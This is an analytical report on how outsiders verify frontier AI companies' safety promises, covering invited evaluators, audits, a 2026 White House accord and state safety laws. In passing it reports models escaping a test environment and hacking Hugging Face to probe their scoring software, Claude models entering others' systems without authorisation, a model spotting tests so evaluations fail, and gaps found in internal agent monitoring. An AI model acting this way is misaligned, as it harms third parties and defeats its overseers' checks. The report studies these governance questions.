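On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a document concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they make it unclear whether a review is now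 mandatory, since the clause applies to reports that cover a highly capable model. Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold without yet having such a model. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

The question may matter less in practice, because Anthropic has already gone beyond the clause. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. But this arrangement is not in the RSP, and Anthropic still listed the July version as current on 2 December. The company could therefore withdraw METR's access without amending the policy.

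### Did the policy lead anyone to check less?

Some people believed the pause commitment was binding. The employee who led the rewrite conceded that it had been easy to get that impression, and one critic gave a secondhand report of hearing the same from Anthropic employees. Both accounts concern what people believed about the policy, and nobody appears to have documented a case in which that belief led an official to drop an inquiry or an evaluator to skip a test. The people most likely to have relied on the promise were employees deciding whether to work at Anthropic, who are not external verifiers.

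There is better evidence that the RSP gave outsiders something to check. On 6 November 2026, Cotra compared METR's assessment with the definition in version 3.4 and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anthropic announced the same conclusion four days later. It had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so Cotra's post may have had no influence on the decision. Even so, Cotra had been able to apply the company's own test using public documents.

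The press also kept paying attention. AP (2026) covered METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Constantin went beyond the August report's headline finding to discuss the missing filters. The frameworks did not stop legislators from acting, and GovAI credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

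Anthropic may be atypical because it publishes a great deal and gives METR access. Journalists and evaluators may also spend time on Anthropic's documents that they would otherwise spend on developers that publish less.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to delay in an appendix on competitors, which covers three situations. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay if necessary to match their precautions. If a competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could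 copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, so that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

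Both clauses give a company a reason to watch its competitors, though not always a good one. OpenAI can relax its rules if it finds a careless rival. Because it must acknowledge the change, it would presumably have to explain what the rival had done, which could expose a dangerous release. But the rival's bad conduct would then lead to weaker safeguards at OpenAI as well.

Anthropic's appendix creates a different problem, because it gives the company little to gain from finding out how careful its competitors are. Its duty to delay begins only when it has clear or strong evidence about them, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. If it cannot tell how careful they are, the duty to match them does not apply. A single careless developer also releases Anthropic from that duty, since the evidence must cover all competitors with highly capable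 models.

The third situation is more promising. A competitor that publishes details of a better and affordable safeguard can press Anthropic to adopt it and check whether it does. If Anthropic thinks industry-wide risk is high and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create, it must also analyse its rivals' safeguards in its Risk Report. If that argument plays a major role in the decision to continue, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

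Neither clause gives a company the right to inspect a rival. A company that wants to hold Anthropic to its promise to delay therefore has a reason to let credible outsiders examine its own safeguards, while a company that would rather no one delayed can refuse to let them.

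## Outside evaluators who test AI companies by invitation

The outsiders who have seen the most inside AI companies were invited in, and they come from a small number of organisations. These include METR, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use them, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute has been building its team since November 2023 and calls it one of the largest of its kind in the world (AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*).

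Companies still do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal.

### How evaluators get access

The company usually decides whether and when an outside test happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to use external parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's promise to work with them "when available and feasible". Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK institute only after releasing it to the public. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review under some conditions, but Anthropic largely judges for itself whether those conditions are met.

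Most evaluators have tested models remotely, through the kind of interface that software developers use. This can show whether a model can find flaws in software, but not what the company's staff let the model do or who watches it. In 2026 some companies began to let evaluators work inside, in what Charnock and colleagues call embedded assessments. The evaluators get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's, usually in its offices. METR did the first such assessment, spending three weeks at Anthropic in March. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later engagement in which outsiders had three weeks of deep access to OpenAI and found gaps in its internal monitoring. OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

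These visits are short by the standards of other industries. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and federal examiners are permanently on site at the largest banks.

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It asked people not to describe that work as an audit (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). By 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were sharing non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report and letting METR publish without their approval. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

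Other agreements leave the company with more control. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that would let a company block the findings and limit evaluators to publishing the purpose and dates of their visit. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would never see the worst results, and some readers might take the visit itself as a good sign.

Some engagements are hard to learn about. METR tells only the researchers directly involved which developer's unreleased model it is testing, and they use codenames (METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026)). In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey about outside testing before release, OpenAI named the organisations it had used, but another company said it preferred not to.

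Outside evaluators get their money from different sources. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The UK institute is publicly funded. Some other evaluators take money from the developers they help evaluate, which creates a conflict of interest. An experiment in Gujarat, discussed later, tested this kind of conflict directly. Relying on donations removes only part of the conflict, because an evaluator that takes no fee still needs the company to invite it back. Charnock and colleagues warn that this need may lead evaluators to soften their findings.

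Government evaluators depend less on companies' goodwill, but they can come under political pressure. In November 2026, AP said that staff at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that political critics have also attacked some private evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

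### An investigation at OpenAI from start to finish

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the models' behavior. Charnock and colleagues describe what happened next.

The evaluators were to spend two days on site. They and OpenAI agreed on a description of the engagement's scope and terms that the evaluators could publish. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information from the evaluators' report.

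The evaluators worked largely from transcripts of the models' activity. They asked OpenAI how it had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts because the first had limitations. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The material was also far more than a small team could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, and these were often unreliable.

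Earlier versions of the report had limitations that the evaluators wanted to fix, and OpenAI agreed to two more visits. They spent six days there in total. Their published report describes the methods, the evidence, the limits on their access and how much the redactions mattered. They found that one of the models' main motivations was to understand how the software that scored them worked.

OpenAI could have refused the extra visits, which would have weakened the report. But the company had strong reasons to cooperate, because its models had harmed another company and people would want an explanation. Under the same terms, an evaluator who found a serious problem unknown outside OpenAI would be in a weaker position, since OpenAI could redact the finding.

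### Testing a model and auditing a promise

Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has adequate safeguards. An evaluator can test whether the model gives that kind of help. But testing the model will not reveal whether staff ran the tests on schedule, whether the results reached the people who decided on the release, whether the safeguards were working on the day of release, or whether anyone overruled an objection. To learn these things and determine whether the company kept its promise, an auditor has to check records and interview the people involved.

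Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a model or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim or commitment is true. They want auditors to do both. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. Its author writes that producing facts about a model and judging a company's evidence seem to need very different skills, and that there may be little benefit in having one organisation do both.

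Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, according to how much an auditor has to take on trust:

- At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess its risks as a whole.
- The third and fourth levels demand progressively more direct checking. At the fourth, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

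According to the January 2026 paper, the first level of the scale is the peak of current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Staff of METR and Apollo Research contributed to the paper, and more auditing would mean more work for groups like theirs. However, the low rating of current practice is unflattering to these groups.

Some later work has come closer to an audit. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it examined the staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. It criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR could not have discovered this by testing Claude. But it was checking Anthropic's argument that the risk was low, not whether Anthropic had done everything its policy required.

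The outside evaluators with the best access have mostly checked things other than whether companies keep their pledges. Nobody appears to have published a full audit of a frontier developer's compliance with its own safety framework. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could one day check whether companies keep promises about the pace of development. As of September 2026, they knew of no embedded assessment that had tested a company's security controls on its own AI agents.

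Model testing may also become less informative. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another LessWrong post, reports that Apollo Research could not get meaningful results from one 2026 Claude model because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. If models behave differently when tested, records of their ordinary use become more valuable, but outsiders need a company's permission to see them.

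### What companies did with the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, Belfer Center, 2026) looked for public evidence that companies act on what evaluators tell them. It drew 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

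Most of these findings did not call for a response, so the researchers narrowed them to 211 adverse findings that were based on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a credible safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of those, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each finding. The company had to have publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A general statement that it took safety seriously would not count. They found no qualifying response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

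The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because it also counts companies that fixed a problem quietly or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator. Quiet fixes do happen. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings from METR's visit in March, and Brundage and colleagues describe safety problems that the British and American institutes found and developers addressed before release. The figure also covers more than invited evaluations, since academics can test a public model without permission. Companies may well treat findings from evaluators they invited differently from findings by outsiders they didn't.

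Even so, outsiders have little way of knowing whether an evaluation had any effect. The researchers found signs that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

Casper and colleagues compare these arrangements with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the fixes. METR's public account of its March visit to Anthropic describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix something. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take unresolved concerns to the company's board and, in the most serious cases, to a government body. They also want companies to publish which recommendations they will adopt. Casper worked on both papers, so the proposals are not entirely independent.

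### Tests by competitors

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than Claude models did. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

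Each company let a competitor publish unflattering findings about it, a freedom many invited evaluators could not count on at the time. But the models were already public, so neither company had to reveal a secret or delay a product. Each company also tested only how the other's models behaved and did not check whether the other was keeping its safety promises.

In September 2026, Elon Musk called for companies to test each other's models before release, and wanted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese developers to take part (Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Testing at that stage could prevent harm as well as document it. It would also show competitors each other's unreleased models, and a company about to launch its own model might be slow to clear a rival's.

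A shared testing body could avoid some of these problems. According to Rubio-Licht, CNN reported on 14 September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

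FINRA is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines those that break the rules. Much of its strength comes from federal law, which requires most firms that deal with the public to join, and from the government agency that supervises it. An AI body without similar backing would still depend on invitations, because a company could stay out or leave after a bad result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a requirement to fix the deficiencies they find.

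### Whether invitations lead to rights of access

Some hope that invited access will prepare the way for compulsory access. Evaluators would learn how the companies work, companies would find that they can host outsiders without losing their secrets, and legislators would see what to require. The history so far partly supports this hope. In about three years, METR went from confidential pilots to publishing reviews and working inside companies. In September 2026, after hosting METR and Redwood, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. OpenAI apparently found hosting them tolerable, but it may have had other motives, such as wanting its competitors to carry the same burden. Its support also doesn't guarantee that the bill will become law.

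Sceptics think companies get credit for scrutiny they can end whenever they like. OpenAI did receive such credit in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which ranked it first for risk assessment partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

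*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing for danger puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because development continues until an outsider shows that a system is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. This is a serious objection to treating a test that finds no danger as permission to proceed. It is less persuasive as an account of how evaluators have affected regulation, because in most places companies had no duty to prove safety that evaluators could have displaced.

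There is less evidence that companies punish critical evaluators. After METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, the company accepted further reviews and promised METR closer access. This counts against the idea that companies simply retaliate against critics, at least for one company that wants a reputation for openness.

A subtler version of the problem is harder to rule out. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may be more willing to commission a review when they expect a good result. Outsiders would then see a series of fairly reassuring reports and never learn about the reviews that companies declined. No one appears to have shown whether legislators have dropped plans for compulsory inspections because invited ones already exist.

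*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that every evaluation end with a public statement of its boundaries, overall result and limitations. Such statements would make it harder for a company to present a narrow test as a broad endorsement. They would not reveal whether a company had invited evaluators selectively unless it also had to disclose the evaluations it had refused or cut short.

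## The White House accord of September 2026

Until September 2026, frontier developers mostly decided individually whether to let outsiders check their work. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with President Trump in which they jointly promised to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign.

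The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments.

### Four layers of control

The text of the accord fits on one page, with the signatures on another. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

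- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend, both in training and after deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
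- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these checkers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

Companies listed on American stock exchanges check their accounts in much the same way, with managers' controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. But the law requires their outside audit, investors can read the auditor's opinion, and a regulator inspects the audit firms. The AI accord has no equivalent. It sets no penalty for a company that ignores it and nobody has the job of enforcing it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

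Only the external auditor could count as external verification. The internal team answers to the company, and so do the directors, even if they are independent of its managers. Even the auditor may not qualify, because the companies promised only that the auditor would report to the board committee, not that they would publish the findings. An auditor who cannot report problems outside the company may still make the company safer, but does not give outsiders a way to check it. In this respect the accord commits companies to less than the 2023 pledges, in which they promised to publish reports on their major new models.

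The phrase "operating as intended" also limits what an audit can establish. If a company intends its filters to catch half of all dangerous requests and they do, an auditor could honestly approve them without deciding whether half is enough.

The companies wrote that developers "should" establish the four layers, which sounds like advice, but they ended by declaring that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it. A critic can fairly hold them to that declaration. Some press coverage went further than either statement. Webindia123 reported that the document "mandates" the controls, which could easily lead readers to think the government had imposed a rule.

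### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. The administration set up a task force to follow up on it, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is called the Super Intelligence Force because Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October.

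On 3 December its leaders met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. According to Stan's list, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have convened the independent board committee to review compliance.

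The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, agree on a summer start date and still be on schedule. The board committee could also hold its January review without hearing from the auditor.

Another difficulty is that the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so an auditor may start work with nothing to audit against. That could be useful if the auditor tells the company that its draft standards are too weak, but the auditor could also be drawn into designing the controls it will later assess.

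The dates make the accord easier to check. In January, reporters can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, whom it hired and what the auditor may look at. The companies may decline to answer most of these questions. Of the five items, they have agreed to announce only the roadmap.

### Who counts as an auditor

In the November Fortune article *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) set out the main objection to the auditing promise. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, explained that the accord leaves open who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality.

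Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, tests what falls within it and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design the controls, its objectivity is questionable. Customers may mistake the report for a general endorsement when the largest risks fell outside its scope. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, independent review of their work, and reports that state their scope, limits and important findings.

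Schellman sells audits of this kind, so Desai has an interest in rules that favour accredited firms. Such rules could make it harder for nonprofit evaluators like METR to do the work, although she concedes that auditors need technical specialists who understand how models behave. But anyone can check her central point by reading the accord, which defines none of these things. The accord also leaves the company to choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement researchers have tested in Gujarat.

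### The case for the accord

The administration presented the accord as an achievement in itself. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Trump compared the document to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Huang argued on commercial grounds that companies earn trust through safety and do not have to choose between trust and innovation.

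The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, welcomed the accord with more reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

There is a reasonable case for the accord. Fierce competitors agreed to the same basic structure without waiting for Congress. Directors who receive an auditor's report will find it harder to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. The gain may be largest at xAI and Nvidia, which were not among the four developers that shared non-public information for METR's Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic and OpenAI had already let evaluators work inside the company. The accord allows them, but does not require them, to replace those evaluators with a hired auditor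 on a narrow contract, which could be a step down.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks seemed to think less remained to be done. The accord's wording is compatible with both views, because the signatories agreed that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law but did not agree on when to do so or what would make it necessary.

### Did the accord stop Warner's bill?

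Mark Warner's bill, which Ted Cruz blocked on the day of the accord's signing, would have given a federal board access to frontier models at least 45 days before release. The accord was a poor substitute for the bill because it gives the government no access to any model, before or after release. A senator might still have treated it as a substitute, but Cruz's stated objections, about the Commerce Department's authority and state laws, were to the bill itself.

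These objections fit positions Cruz had taken long before the accord. In 2025 he championed a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Later that year he introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules that hindered them.

Cruz was also negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and those talks had been in trouble for weeks. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September that the senators disagreed about how far the legislation should go. Early on 29 September, before the signing, Cruz told Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that he was frustrated by the delay. Both senators said their committee would not act before the election.

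The next day, 30 September, Cruz blocked a bill that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) describes. The bill's sponsor, Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, had long disagreed with him about how to regulate AI. The accord does not deal with deepfakes, so it cannot have made her bill look unnecessary, and Cruz apparently did not need an industry pledge to block an AI bill.

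The accord therefore probably did not cause the objection. More likely, both came from Trump and Cruz's largely shared preference for leaving AI companies free of new rules. Trump had been resisting calls for AI safety rules, and on the morning of the signing he promised not to "stifle" the technology. But a general dislike of regulation does not explain everything Cruz did, since he said he wanted to move forward with the bill he was negotiating. As chairman of the Commerce Committee, he also had an ordinary reason to resist a rival bill.

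The accord does not fit Egorov and Harstad's model well. In that model, a firm restrains itself to hold off an active regulator. Here the president wanted the companies to police themselves, and some technology leaders had suggested slowing frontier development. If the accord was meant to hold off Congress, the White House may have wanted that as much as the industry did.

The accord could still affect later bills. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to come in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Those weeks overlap with the first deadlines under the accord. A senator who would rather not vote can now suggest waiting for the auditors' findings, even though the auditors have no deadline for producing them. If senators make that argument, it will be much better evidence of forestalling than the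 events of 29 September.

### Early access for the government

Trump had already signed a closer substitute for Warner's bill, a June 2026 executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The government's dealings with developers looked less voluntary in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

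A company that has watched a competitor lose its two best models has a strong reason to volunteer, so the framework is weak evidence about the effects of purely voluntary commitments. But it complicates the idea that the administration simply stopped checking AI companies, because officials gained early access to models and showed that they could force a company to withdraw one. Three months after the Commerce Department used its existing authority in this way, Cruz objected to giving it more authority over AI.

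Outsiders learn very little from this kind of checking. In early November, The Information reported that the government would not disclose details of how the framework operated (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). According to PBS News, staff at the federal testing centre were also reporting informally to the White House. If the White House can influence both the testers and the decision to hold back a model, the public cannot tell whether that decision rests on test results or politics.

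Warner's bill would have given the government at least 15 more days with each model. More importantly, it would have given a named board a legal right to that access. Under the June framework, the amount of checking depends on what officials request, and a later administration could request nothing.

### Scrutiny after the signing

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The reporters must have started work well before the accord, so the story shows only that the signing did not stop its publication. OpenAI's staff had apparently noticed the danger, but executives ignored them. A new internal team under the accord could also be ignored, unless the board committee hears its warnings and acts on them.

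Pressure for legislation had been building in Congress before the accord. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on one of them (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner promised to keep pushing for the safety bill, although he expected Congress to be away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore).

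Some of the signatories wanted legislation too. In the month it signed the accord, OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, which includes a requirement to embed outside evaluators. The accord is less demanding, since a company can comply by hiring an auditor who works mostly from documents the company supplies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and listed steps that Anthropic had already taken towards them voluntarily. Amodei wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

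Companies that saw the accord as a way to avoid laws would have had little reason to publicly support a bill. But a company risks little by supporting a bill that is unlikely to pass, and it may prefer a law whose terms it has helped to shape. OpenAI's and Anthropic's comments to legislators about particular clauses would be more informative than their public endorsements.

The accord also did not deter a lawsuit. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, which account for every signatory except Nvidia. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten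 humanity. The request is ambitious and may well fail, but if the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs could obtain internal documents that the accord would not require auditors to publish.

It is hard to say how much the accord affected this scrutiny. Models had been breaking into other organisations' systems for months, which would have drawn journalists, legislators and lawyers to the subject anyway. Even if scrutiny grew after the signing, it could have grown more without the accord. But the accord did not persuade outsiders in general to stop looking. The public record shows that they have kept asking for access, though so far they have obtained no new legal right to it.

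One of the November proposals, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would fill the main gap in the accord's auditing promise. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, in an arrangement modeled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. They could report that a company's controls were inadequate even if they worked as the company intended.

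## Laws that enforce companies' own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that are less demanding than the proposal for federal hazard levels. Under these laws, each developer writes its own safety rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them.

All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers specified topics, and then to follow it. The states do not set an acceptable level of risk. California's law, SB 53, "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities laws, which make companies disclose their risks and leave investors to judge them. The AI laws are stricter in one respect, because a developer must comply with its safety framework while it is in effect, whereas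 a company can usually abandon a business plan it has described to investors.

### From a broken promise to a fine

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini and Nolan (2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's reply in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

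OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The models' system cards, which describe the models and their tests, did not mention the tiers. Instead, OpenAI published evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says that the older framework does not assess loss of control, the danger OpenAI had recently warned about.

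OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The law makes that position awkward. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results, by the time it releases a model. OpenAI seems either to have assigned tiers privately and left out the results, or to have assigned none and broken its framework. It could answer that its Preparedness evaluations were the assessments, and that the law lets it publish the summaries in a system card. That answer is more convincing for cyberattacks than for loss of control.

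The Midas Project cannot sue under this part of the law. Only the state attorney general can, and would have to prove the violation in a civil case. The penalty depends on severity, up to a maximum of $1 million per violation. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. The duty to have a framework applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The loss of trust from a judgment that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules might well hurt the company more than the fine.

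Even OpenAI's statement that it is confident carries some legal risk. SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, critics could only ask for an explanation.

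### How the three laws differ

The three laws have nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers, defined in nearly the same way |
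| Must publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Safety framework; report on each new model; audit results |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
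| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside evaluators and to state in their report on each new model how much those evaluators were involved. As with the Seoul pledges, a company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

New York nearly went further with a version of its RAISE Act that required an independent audit every year and a published summary of the results, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has no audit requirement, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for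 a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* explains that the negotiators wanted to bring the Act closer to California's law.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and charges developers for the office's costs. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with this office.

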